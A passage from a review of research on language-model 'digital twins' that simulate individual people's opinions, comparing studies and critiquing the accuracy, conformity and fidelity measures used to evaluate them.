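| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's bias was statistically significant after Pohl and colleagues corrected for testing six models. The average bias is a group score, even though the researchers calculated it from matched pairs, because it equals the difference between the two group averages. The lack of a significant bias in the other five models therefore doesn't show that they simulated individual participants well. The error per person is the matched score, and GPT-5-Mini had the second-largest error despite having the smallest bias.

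The five models did not reproduce the spread of final stances either. In a separate test, all six models' distributions differed significantly from the participants' distribution. Most of the models gave too many neutral answers and too few at the extremes. They also changed stance more often than people did, but usually in smaller steps. Frequent small changes and rare large ones can produce a similar average, so a tester should report both how often stances change and by how much.

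The comment rankings give a first hint of whether the models reproduced participants' reasons. If a model captured what persuaded a participant, its ranking should resemble that participant's. The average correlation between the two was between −0.04 and 0.02 for every model, so they were practically unrelated. The models also tended to rank the same comments highest no matter whom they were simulating, while real participants disagreed with each other.

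The wording of the statements also affected some models. Half of the participants saw each statement in a negated form. People who read the statement in favour of a universal basic income lowered their support by 0.43 points on average, and those who read the opposing statement lowered theirs by 0.36. Gemini's simulated participants lowered their support by 0.54 points with the first wording but by only 0.05 with the second. A tester who used only one wording could have mistaken the effect of the wording for a response to the comments.

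The starting stance was the most useful information in the prompt. When the models had to generate the starting stances from the other details, all six produced the wrong distribution, and updating from these generated stances led to significantly biased final stances. Removing the demographics and personality scores while keeping the real starting stance made no consistent difference in the three models that Pohl and colleagues tested this way.

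But supplying the starting stance also makes a low error easier to get. A program that repeated each participant's first answer would be right about everyone whose opinion didn't change. Its average error would equal the average size of the participants' actual changes, so a tester can calculate this baseline without running a model. A simulation whose error is no lower than the baseline has not been shown to predict change.

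### Conformity and inconsistency

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) let the models generate the starting views. They repeated an earlier experiment in which participants rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), then saw other people's responses and could change their own. They built digital twins of 341 participants from their demographics and personality scores. Each participant had completed three rounds, which gave 1,023 cases for each of 12 open-weight models.

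The twins' starting ratings were a poor match for those of their participants, with a correlation of only 0.31 for the best model. People's average rating was 2.25, while the averages of the six reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) ranged from 0.86 to 1.88. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have been better at recognising this. If so, their ratings partly reflected whether a statement was true rather than whether the participant believed it.

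To measure conformity, the researchers took the gap between the average rating a participant saw and the participant's own first rating, then correlated it with how far that rating then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, as high as 0.55, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. Proma and colleagues conclude that the models conform more than people do.

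However, the measure subtracts the participant's first rating from both quantities, and this alone makes them correlate. If someone picks a random rating each time and ignores what others said, a high first rating will probably be followed by a lower second one. The average of the other people's ratings will probably be lower too, so the person seems to move towards them. With four other people whose ratings vary as much as this person's own, the expected correlation is about 0.6, higher than any model's score. The prompt for the second rating reminded the model of its first one, but Proma and colleagues used a temperature of 1.2, which makes replies more random, so some of the apparent conformity could be inconsistency.

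The conformity score and its comparison with people both describe the sample as a whole. The matched score in this study is the correlation between how far each twin moved and how far its real counterpart moved, and this correlation was weak.

Generated starting views can also distort later measurements. In the last stage, participants chose whom to follow. The models' choices closely resembled people's, but the models followed people whose ratings were further from their own (1.14 points on average, against 0.95 for real participants). Proma and colleagues take this as a sign that models reproduce people's preference for following like-minded people less well. But a twin that followed the same people as its real counterpart would also show a larger distance if it had started from the wrong rating.

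### Public and private opinions

People in these two studies read what others thought but didn't talk to them. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first released in October, contains conversations between 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants first privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 and explained their rating. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes with a different member of their group. Finally, they gave their private opinion again.

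Each participant's digital twin received that person's demographics, starting private opinion and first post. In the easier of two tests, the twin read the real conversation so far and wrote the next message. In the main test, the twins exchanged messages with each other, so after the first post each twin responded to text that other twins had generated.

Chuang and colleagues calculated three errors, separately for public and private opinions. (Another model, GPT-5-mini, read each post and estimated its stance on the six-point scale, agreeing with human labels about 90% of the time.)

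- **Opinion error** is the average distance between a twin's later opinions and the real person's. It is a score for matched individuals.
- **Update error** compares how far the two moved. If a participant goes from 2 to 3 and the twin goes from 2 to 5, the error is 2. This is also a score for matched individuals.
- **Convergence error** compares groups. For each group, the researchers calculated how much the standard deviation of the four opinions changed, then took the distance between the real change and the simulated one.

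Because the twin starts from the real person's opinion, the update error is just the distance between their final opinions. For private opinions, the opinion error measures almost the same thing. Chuang and colleagues found that models with a low opinion error also had a low update error, but much of that agreement follows from how the two errors are calculated. The update error adds separate information only when the simulated person can start from a different opinion than the real person's.

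The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, before and after fine-tuning on the real conversations. They come from the main test, which covered 32 topics that Chuang and colleagues left out of the fine-tuning.

| | People | Llama | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in spread, public | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Change in spread, private | −0.08 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| Update error, public | | 1.70 | 1.10 |
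| Update error, private | | 1.79 | 0.99 |

In public, opinions in the original model's groups converged about as much as those in the real groups. In private, they converged almost six times as much as people's did. A tester who looked only at the posts would have missed this premature agreement. The public result is also misleading because the change in spread was almost exactly right, while the average twin's movement was wrong by 1.70 points on a 1-to-6 scale.

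When the test used new groups on familiar topics, the same model converged too much both in public and in private, as did the other two models that Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned, Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral-7B. Before fine-tuning, their changes in spread ranged from −0.33 to −0.67 across the public and private tests, while people's stayed close to −0.1. One participant in the study distrusted news organisations because billionaires own them, and still said so in the last round. The original Llama's twin of this person said it had changed its mind and ended at 6, the opposite end of the scale, while the fine-tuned model's twin stayed at 1.

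Reminders of the starting view reduce this convergence. When Chuang and colleagues removed the private opinion and first post from the memory of another model, GPT-4o-mini, spread fell by 0.57 instead of 0.28 in public and by 0.59 instead of 0.32 in private. Changing the temperature had much less effect on Llama, whose groups converged at every setting.

### When individual and group scores disagree

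DEBATE also fits a version of the DeGroot model to people's answers. In the main test with new groups, the fitted weights show that people moved only a little towards their partners. For private opinions, the best fit put a weight of 0.92 on the participant's own view and 0.08 on the partner's in each round. For public opinions, the weight on the participant's own view was 0.86.

Even so, the fitted formula reduced the public spread by 0.37, while people reduced it by only 0.08. This is probably because Chuang and colleagues chose the weights to minimise the error for each participant. When it is hard to predict which way someone will move, a guess nearer the middle risks a smaller error, and such guesses for four people end up close together. A tester who fits a model to individuals therefore still has to check the group. Llama's public result had the opposite problem, with a good group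 figure but poor individual predictions.

Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, examined the same problem with small statistical models that predict how language-model agents change their opinions. Information about an agent's neighbours improved the prediction of its next opinion in all 16 settings that Itkin tested on public data, but it improved forecasts of the group only under some conditions. A forecast of several rounds uses its own earlier predictions as input, so an error in one round can affect the predictions for every agent in the next. Because the agents are simulated, the results apply to the forecasting method and don't show how people behave.

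Simulated discussions between language models face the same difficulty. Pohl and colleagues use the term "simulation drift" for the risk that a simulation that begins with real opinions will depend on less and less realistic ones as it continues. Their experiment had only one round, so it couldn't measure drift. But in DEBATE, the fine-tuned Llama made larger errors when it continued from generated conversations than when it read the real ones, as one would expect if drift occurs.

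### Movement without influence

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated people come to agree because they persuade each other. They used a control called a sealed monologue, in which each agent speaks as many times as in a debate but sees only its own earlier contributions.

They first ran debates on Korean environmental and family policy, with three agents on each side. Across six models, 41% to 50% of the agents changed sides over three rounds, compared with 39% to 44% in the sealed monologues. For five of the models, the average final split differed between the two conditions by less than half an agent out of six. The other agents did have some effect in particular debates, because a debate and its monologue differed by more than two runs of the same monologue did, but most of the movement did not depend on them.

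Jang and colleagues then compared a simulated discussion with a real one. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether the country should resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after three days of discussion. The researchers created 498 agents from respondents' records in the first survey, giving each agent the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six.

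The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
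| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real discussion barely changed the panel's split, while simulated discussion moved the share by up to 18 points. All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, although the real panel favoured resuming it. Four already had that majority after reading the summaries, before discussion. Discussion reversed the majority only for GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash, and sealed monologues also reversed it for both.

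All six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction when asked directly, with no person to imitate, so ignorance of the real outcome doesn't explain the mismatch. The simulated session was much simpler than the real one, which had expert speakers, questions and moderators. That limits what the comparison can establish about discussion, but it can't explain why five of the six models were significantly wrong before the information stage.

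In another test, Jang and colleagues showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label on it. When the label attributed the argument to another participant, 10% to 57% of agents switched sides, depending on the model. With no label, 36% to 91% switched. When the label presented the argument as the agent's own last contribution, 81% to 93% switched.

This seems to conflict with the finding that models conform too much. In DEBATE, the original Llama also moved towards its conversation partners more strongly than people did. But simulated people can come to agree without influencing each other if each drifts towards the answer the model tends to give. Someone at one end of a scale who drifts inwards will usually also move towards their partner, who is probably on that side. Measures based on the gap between two people can't separate this drift from influence,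 but a sealed monologue can. The studies also used different models and tasks, so both accounts may be right in their own settings.

Reminding agents of their starting position reduces the drift, but it can also stop them from changing sides at all. In the policy debates, 40% to 49% of agents changed sides when they started from their own survey answer and were not reminded of it. Adding one line that restated the answer reduced this to between 0% and 15%, with GPT-6-sol at 0%. An agent that never moves is no better a model of a persuadable person than one that moves on its own. In the reactor study, telling agents their respondent's real first answer brought the final shares closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents took the side they were told. Transcripts don't reveal this problem, since debates in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well on respect, reasoning and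 response to others' points as those in which some did.

All the scores against the real panel's later surveys are for the group as a whole, because the organisers didn't release individual answers to them. The steady split also hides how many people changed their answers. The undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% in the first survey to 3.3% by the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming construction therefore rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting it rose from about 28% to 39%. At least 32% of the panel changed their answer while the headline figure moved by two points, much as in the example of the two camera polls.

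## Predicting what one person thinks now

When Pohl and colleagues simulated people reading Reddit comments, a participant's own starting stance was the most useful information in the prompt. A digital twin usually lacks this information, because someone who sends one to a debate as their delegate wants it to handle questions they have never answered. The model therefore has to infer their current view from other things they have said. In HugAgent's version of this task, the model must also predict the reason weights, but most studies test only the answer.

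### Building and scoring a digital twin

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built a public dataset that several later studies reuse. Their procedure is typical:

1. **Collect a person's data.** In early 2025, 2,058 American adults answered 500 questions over three surveys. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and risk, classic experiments on judgement, and whether to buy 40 products at given prices.
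2. **Hold some answers back.** The researchers set aside 88 questions, namely the judgement experiments and the purchases.
3. **Ask the model.** The prompt contained the person's other answers as plain text. The model then answered the 88 questions as that person.
4. **Ask the person again.** A fourth survey, about two weeks after the third, repeated the 88 questions.
5. **Compare.** The researchers scored both the twin's answers and the person's repeated answers against the person's original ones.

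For a yes-or-no question, accuracy is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. For a question with a scale, it is

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for the people themselves. Random answers scored 59.2%, because an answer close to the person's still scores high.

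How hard the test is depends largely on what is held back. If the record contains a near copy of a test question, the model only has to find it. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested its system more strictly on the same dataset, using people and products that it had not used in development. Even so, success on that test is evidence only about purchases, and doesn't show that the system would predict Ruth's view of street cameras.

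### Normalised accuracy

People don't always repeat their own answers, so it would be unfair to expect a twin to match 100% of them. Park and colleagues therefore divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own:

normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's test-retest accuracy

A score of 1 means that the twin predicts the person's first answers as well as the person's second answers do. The first version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used GPT-4o. An AI interviewer conducted the two-hour interviews, following a script that sociologists had written for another project and that included questions such as "Tell me the story of your life." The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and backgrounds, and answered them again two weeks later. The twins matched the person's answer exactly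 68.85% of the time, while people repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. The normalised accuracy was therefore 0.85.

The normalised accuracy for Twin-2K-500 is about 0.88, but this is not comparable with Park and colleagues' figure because random guessing would have scored 0.72 in Twin-2K-500 and about 0.33 in their study. Their baseline was lower because they counted only exact matches, on questions with an average of 3.7 options.

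Normalised accuracy also has a more basic problem, which a small example makes clear. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, and 70 say yes. When they answer again two weeks later, 70 say yes again, but only 80 people give the same answer as before. Here are three ways of simulating them:

| | Simulated "yes" answers | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
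| "Yes" for everyone | 100 | 70% | 87.5% | none |
| Random answers, 70% of them "yes" | 70 | 58% | 72.5% | 0 |
| A twin with some personal information | 70 | 70% | 87.5% | 0.29 |
| The same people asked again | 70 | 80% | 100% | 0.52 |

The twin in the third row predicts yes for 55 of the 70 people who answered yes and for 15 of the 30 who didn't, so it has learned something about how people differ. Predicting yes for everyone explains none of those differences, yet it gets the same normalised accuracy of 87.5%. The random answers match the population's shares on average but have the lowest accuracy.

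Ahn and colleagues found something similar with real data when they reconstructed the Twin-2K-500 test and added a baseline that predicted, for every question, the average answer of the other participants. This baseline reached 92.6% of people's own test-retest accuracy, while the twins reached 89.0%. The twins had a long record of each person's answers and still did worse than a method with no information about the person.

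### A test on new studies

Several of the questions in Twin-2K-500 come from famous experiments, and a model may have read about the results. When asked to estimate how many African countries belong to the UN, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, 54. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, partly avoided this problem by inviting the same participants back for 19 further studies, many of them newly designed. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation. Four of the six people who created Twin-2K-500 also worked on this test of its twins.

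The researchers compared the full twins with simpler simulations:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between the full record and the demographic facts was not statistically significant, but the correlation did improve. Peng and colleagues calculated it separately for each outcome, across all the participants, so a model can raise it only by telling people apart. (The model with no personal information scored above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

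Peng and colleagues explain how one score can improve without the other. Two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, one at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. Their demographic twins both give 3, while their full twins give 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control. Such twins could help a campaign find the people most open to a policy but still predict poorly whether any one of them supports it.

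The correlations were lower on political outcomes and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, both of which matter for pluralistic alignment. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 by default and also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with the temperature set to zero. A better model might not have improved much on this, because the outcomes were hard to predict from these records. The correlation stayed below 0.29 even when the researchers trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on the same records and up to 650 people's real answers to the question it had to predict.

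### Removing the average answer

A model can look accurate across many questions just by learning that most people like free healthcare and dislike hidden fees. To remove this advantage, Ahn and colleagues subtract the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the twin's:

d = person's answer − average answer

d̂ = twin's answer − average answer

If the average support for cameras is 5 and Ruth answers 3, her deviation from the average, d, is −2. If her twin predicts 4, her predicted deviation, d̂, is −1, which correctly places her below average. The squared correlation between d and d̂ across all people and questions, which Ahn and colleagues call the de-meaned R², is the share of individual variation that the twins explain.

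They applied it to four datasets, including the American National Election Studies, which survey voters, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science studies.

| | Twins' accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Individual variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies (GPT-4.1) | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 (GPT-4.1-mini) | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| Election Studies (GPT-3) | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
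| SocSci210 (fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B) | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The average answer did best in every comparison. The best result in the last column came mostly from questions about party and ideology, which are easy to guess from the rest of a voter's profile.

People usually quote the figures from an earlier version of the paper, 3.05% of individual variation against 53.6% for the human retest benchmark. The revised version tests a better setup of the same twins, with the temperature at zero, and reports the 4.4% in the table and a higher benchmark of 61.2%. Both versions cover more than 400,000 participants and about 6,000 questions and outcomes, nearly all from SocSci210, but the retest benchmark is based on the 2,058 participants in Twin-2K-500.

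This benchmark estimates how much individual variation is stable, and so how much a perfect predictor could explain, not how well people score when they repeat their answers. A person's earlier answer is itself somewhat noisy, so it would explain only 0.612², or about 37%, of the variation in later answers. The twins' 5.3% in Twin-2K-500 is roughly a seventh of that. The gap is still very large, though smaller than in the usual comparison.

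Ahn and colleagues also divided the individual variation in Twin-2K-500 into three parts. Some people giving generally higher answers accounted for 6.4%. A further 54.8% was specific to a person and a question, as when someone who rates most policies highly consistently rates cameras low. The remaining 38.8% was noise. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, whereas the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

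The twins clearly do contain some personal information, but very little. Ahn and colleagues ran a swap test, a control that breaks the link between a record and its owner, by randomly reassigning the twins' predictions to other participants 10,000 times. In the earlier version of the analysis, the correct pairs scored 3.05%, while the highest score from any reassignment was 0.028%.

It is harder to say whether the records lacked the necessary information or the models failed to use it. Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, explained 15.4% of the individual variation in Twin-2K-500 from the same records, almost three times as much as the twins did. The comparison is unequal because the regression was trained on other people's answers to the test question, but it shows that the records contained more information than the twins used.

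### Which information helps

Demographics are easy to collect but often add little to predictions of a person's opinions. In *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024), simulated people who received only demographic facts did not match human opinions. Giving each simulated person one real opinion greatly improved the match on related topics but did not improve it on unrelated ones. The researchers identified related topics from a survey covering 64 topics, which fell into nine groups.

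*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of information directly, using the votes of 5,775 Debate.org members on statements such as "Euthanasia should be legal". The oldest 80% of each member's votes could go into the prompt, and the model had to predict the rest. To prevent leaks, the researchers removed earlier statements that closely resembled a test statement. The scores below, from the January 2026 version, are averages over nine small open-weight models. The measure, macro F1, gives equal weight to "agree" and "disagree", so a model can't score well by always choosing the more common answer. Guessing would score about 50%.

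| Information in the prompt | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 50.5% |
| Demographics | 56.0% |
| Earlier stances | 56.5% |
| Both | 57.8% |

The best model, Phi-4, reached 63.5% when given both demographics and earlier stances. Demographics helped more on politics and religion, while earlier stances helped more on subjects like cars and travel. Malone and colleagues conclude that political and religious beliefs are more closely tied to social identity. However, their "demographics" include each person's political and religious ideology. Telling a model that someone is agnostic already gives it one of that person's beliefs about God, so its success on religious statements is little evidence of how well age, gender or income predict religious beliefs.

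Park and colleagues provide the best evidence on longer records and current models. The latest version of their study, from November 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the model's accuracy on the General Social Survey.

| Information used | Accuracy | Share of retest accuracy | Progress from the most common answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
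| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same people asked again | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is more informative than normalised accuracy because it measures improvement over what a tester could score without any personal information. Demographics provide almost none of the possible improvement, while an interview provides half of it.

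The interview result is barely higher than the 68.85% in the 2024 version, despite a much newer model, so the data seems to be part of what limits accuracy. The two tests aren't identical, though, because the retest figure also differs between the versions. Longer interviews may not help much. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

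Some of the success comes from information already in the interviews. Participants directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Using such evidence is legitimate, but it is easier than predicting an opinion the person never came close to expressing.

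Longer records also did not improve predictions of behaviour. In five economic games, where participants decided how to divide or risk real money, twins with both interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that every participant would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28.

A short description of a person can preserve much of the information in a record of their judgements. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) used a model to infer the values that might explain a person's past judgements and summarised them in a "value profile". The profiles kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the judgements. Grouping people by their value profiles also predicted their judgements far better than using the same number of demographic groups.

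Fine-tuning works best when the test resembles the training. The fine-tuned model in the table, Qwen3.5-27B, had trained on participants' responses from the same study, which would not exist for a new question. In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of individual variation in the studies it had trained on but only 0.7% in new ones, compared with 1.8% for GPT-4o-mini without this fine-tuning. Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 participants made the spread of its answers more realistic but its predictions of individual differences worse.

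### Replies from defenders of digital twins

Park and colleagues answer the criticism from the 19 studies. They confirm that twins with only demographic data are too generic. These twins agreed with a simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time, but with the real person only 61%. Twins that also had interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73%. The richer data also roughly halved most of the other distortions they measured, such as answers that vary too little between people, but it did not reduce the twins' unrealistic rationality in the economic games.

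The comparison with the most common answer strengthens this reply. No method that gives everyone the same answer can match more than 59.3% of answers exactly, so a twin that reaches 72.8% must be distinguishing between people. That result is better than any in the four datasets Ahn and colleagues examined, and a difference in scoring can't explain the whole gap. The survey questions were probably closer to the participants' records than the 19 new studies were, and the model was newer. Peng and colleagues mention that Simile, a company based on this work, has raised $100 million, which is a reason to want independent tests on the same interviews.

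The average-answer baseline shows whether a high score requires any knowledge of the individual, and it does this even if a company couldn't use it in practice. Some object to the baseline because a researcher has to ask people a question to know their average answer, which twins are often meant to avoid. Ahn and colleagues cite a study by Jia and colleagues that left out a similar baseline for this reason. Twins do reduce the need to collect answers. In the 19 studies, twins that had seen no answers to a new question achieved the same correlation as XGBoost trained on about 180 people's answers to it.

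*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which builds twins from existing survey panels, sets a lower standard. It accepts that every twin loses some information about the person, and describes a twin's behaviour as something that a similar person might have done. That may be enough for market research, where one plausible customer can replace another, but it isn't enough for a delegate, because Ruth has not agreed to let a similar person speak for her.

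### Matching the score to the claim

In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds of fidelity that a single accuracy score mixes together. Structural fidelity means the simulation reproduces relationships between variables, such as how political orientation relates to belief in false claims. Marginal fidelity means the simulated distributions match the real ones. Individual fidelity means each simulated person tracks the corresponding real person.

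They tested all three on a 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them true. Each person's discernment score was their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. The researchers used 74 people as a pilot sample and predicted the other 1,392.

| Method | Structural (1 is perfect) | Marginal distance (0 is perfect) | Individual correlation |
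|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Prompt with five people's answers as examples, all claims at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Model fine-tuned on the pilot to choose among the answer options | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Adding examples from the pilot to the prompt cut the marginal distance by two-thirds but barely improved the individual correlation. Asking about one claim at a time improved that correlation more. The best correlation, 0.37, explains only about 14% of the variance in discernment. Among the 215 conservatives, the correlation fell to 0.17 and structural fidelity fell from 0.85 to 0.40, though both figures are uncertain because the group is small.

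Discernment is an average over many claims, so a model can predict it fairly well without knowing which particular claims a person believes. A tester who wants to use twins to predict single answers needs a stricter score:

| Claim about the simulation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It gets the average opinion right | Difference between the real and simulated averages |
| It gets the spread of opinion right | Distance between the two sets of answer shares |
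| It shows which people are more in favour | Correlation across people, calculated separately for each question |
| It predicts a person's actual answer | Error per person, compared with guessing the average or most common answer |
| It can stand in for a particular person | Both of the individual scores above, on new questions, with a swap test and a retest benchmark |

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines whether the personal information in twins is strong and stable enough for researchers to survey fewer real people. A good score on held-out answers isn't enough to show that it is.

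Researchers also cannot calculate the individual scores for some simulated populations. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes a platform that uses the Twin-2K-500 participants by default but also accepts invented people who represent segments of a population. Invented people have no real answers to compare with the simulated ones, so a study that uses them can support only claims about groups.

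## Predicting how one person's view changes: the HugAgent benchmark

A twin given Ruth's rating of street cameras, 7 out of 10, still has to predict what she will think after the city announces that it will keep the footage. HugAgent tests this kind of prediction. Like Pohl's Reddit experiment and DEBATE, it measures people's views before and after an intervention, but it also records how much particular reasons matter to each person.

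### How the researchers collected the answers

Li and colleagues recruited more than 120 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the 54 whose survey and interview passed quality checks. They paid participants more than $8,350 in total. The topics were universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning changes to allow larger and taller apartment buildings in a neighbourhood.

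Each person began with a questionnaire:

1. They gave their age, income, housing situation and other background details.
2. They rated their support for the policy from 1 to 10.
3. They rated how much each of 10 to 13 reasons mattered to that view, from 1 to 5.
4. They read hypothetical scenarios. After each one, they rated their support again, along with a shorter list of reasons.

The healthcare scenarios included household savings of $3,000 a year and a system that covers only essential services. One surveillance scenario put local people in control of the cameras. In a zoning scenario, rents fell by 10% to 15% after the city allowed more apartments.

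A chatbot then interviewed each person, who could type or speak. It opened with general questions, such as how far they supported the policy and why, and followed up on the ideas they mentioned. In some follow-up questions, it asked whether a particular factor raised or lowered support, and the answers became test questions. The chatbot never mentioned the scenario answers, so a model can't find them in the transcript.

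| | Healthcare | Surveillance | Zoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items on the current belief state | 108 | 122 | 126 | 356 |
| Items on the belief update | 472 | 364 | 550 | 1,386 |

The benchmark also includes 500 synthetic agents whose views follow scripted rules. They are useful for checking that a test runs properly, but not for measuring how well a model predicts people. All the scores below are for the 54 human participants.

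### One person's answers on cameras

One participant told the chatbot that people would oppose a surveillance system they couldn't trust, that safety was the priority, and that a community needs time to build confidence. In the state item, the model has to predict whether this person thinks greater accuracy and reliability would have a positive or negative effect on support for cameras, and "positive" follows almost directly from the interview.

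The update item describes a system that keeps footage for only two days and lets people check it only after a problem. The participant rated their support under this system at 8. They gave privacy a weight of 4, and gave freedom and "policy persistence" a weight of 1 each.

Suppose a model predicts 6 for support, 3 for privacy, 2 for freedom and 3 for policy persistence. HugAgent accepts an error of up to two points on the ten-point scale and one point on the five-point scale. The model therefore gets the first three right and the last one wrong, for an accuracy of 75%.

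The two tasks differ more than their formal notation shows. The first is defined as recovering the whole belief state, (s, w), but this state item has only two possible answers, and random guessing scores 51.89% on state items overall. An update item has five or ten possible answers, so a state score of 75% can't be compared directly with an update score of 65%.

Some interview questions are also ambiguous about whose support they mean. When the chatbot asked one participant about the relationship between low-income people and support for upzoning, the participant predicted that low-income people would support it but existing residents would not. A label based on such an answer may record what the participant thinks influences public opinion instead of what influences the participant's own view, which the benchmark requires.

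### What counts as a correct update

The tolerance bands are generous, since a guess of 5 or 6 is within two points of half of all possible stances. They can also hide the change that the task is meant to test. If Ruth's support fell from 7 to 5, a model that predicted no change would still be scored as correct. Only a larger fall, such as her drop to 3, would make that prediction count as wrong.

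Li and colleagues therefore also report directional accuracy:

directional accuracy = 0.3 × D + 0.7 × S

D, for change detection, is the share of items on which the model correctly predicts whether the person's answer changed. S, for direction, is the share of items on which the model and the person moved the same way, counting only items where both changed. Li and colleagues give S more weight because a model can often guess whether an answer changed, while getting the direction right is better evidence that it understands the change.

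S leaves out every change the model misses. Suppose six people out of ten change their minds. A model correctly predicts that one of them will become more supportive, but predicts that the other nine people will stay where they are. It is right about the four who didn't change and the one whose change it predicted, so D is 0.5. S is 1, because its only prediction of change was right. Its directional accuracy is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1, or 85%, even though it missed five of the six changes. No model in the main results scores that high.

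The last measure is an overall index, the average-to-individual score:

raw index = ½ state accuracy + ¼ directional accuracy + ⅛ update accuracy + ⅛ error score

The error score is higher when the average error on updates is lower. Li and colleagues then rescale the result so that random guessing scores 0 and people's own retest answers score 100. Half of the index comes from predicting the current view, so a model can rank well without predicting updates well. For example, GPT-5.1 beats GPT-4o on update accuracy by four points but ranks ninth of 15 on the index, while GPT-4o ranks third.

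### How well the models did

Eighteen participants answered the questions again after 14 days, and Li and colleagues used the 13 whose demographic answers were the same both times. These 13 participants' test-retest consistency is the human ceiling in the table. Average error is measured on a five-point scale.

| | State accuracy | Update accuracy | Average error on updates | Directional accuracy | Index |
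|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same people asked again | 84.84% | 85.66% | 0.68 | 88.92% | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.39% | 67.57% | 1.24 | 79.56% | 69.84 |
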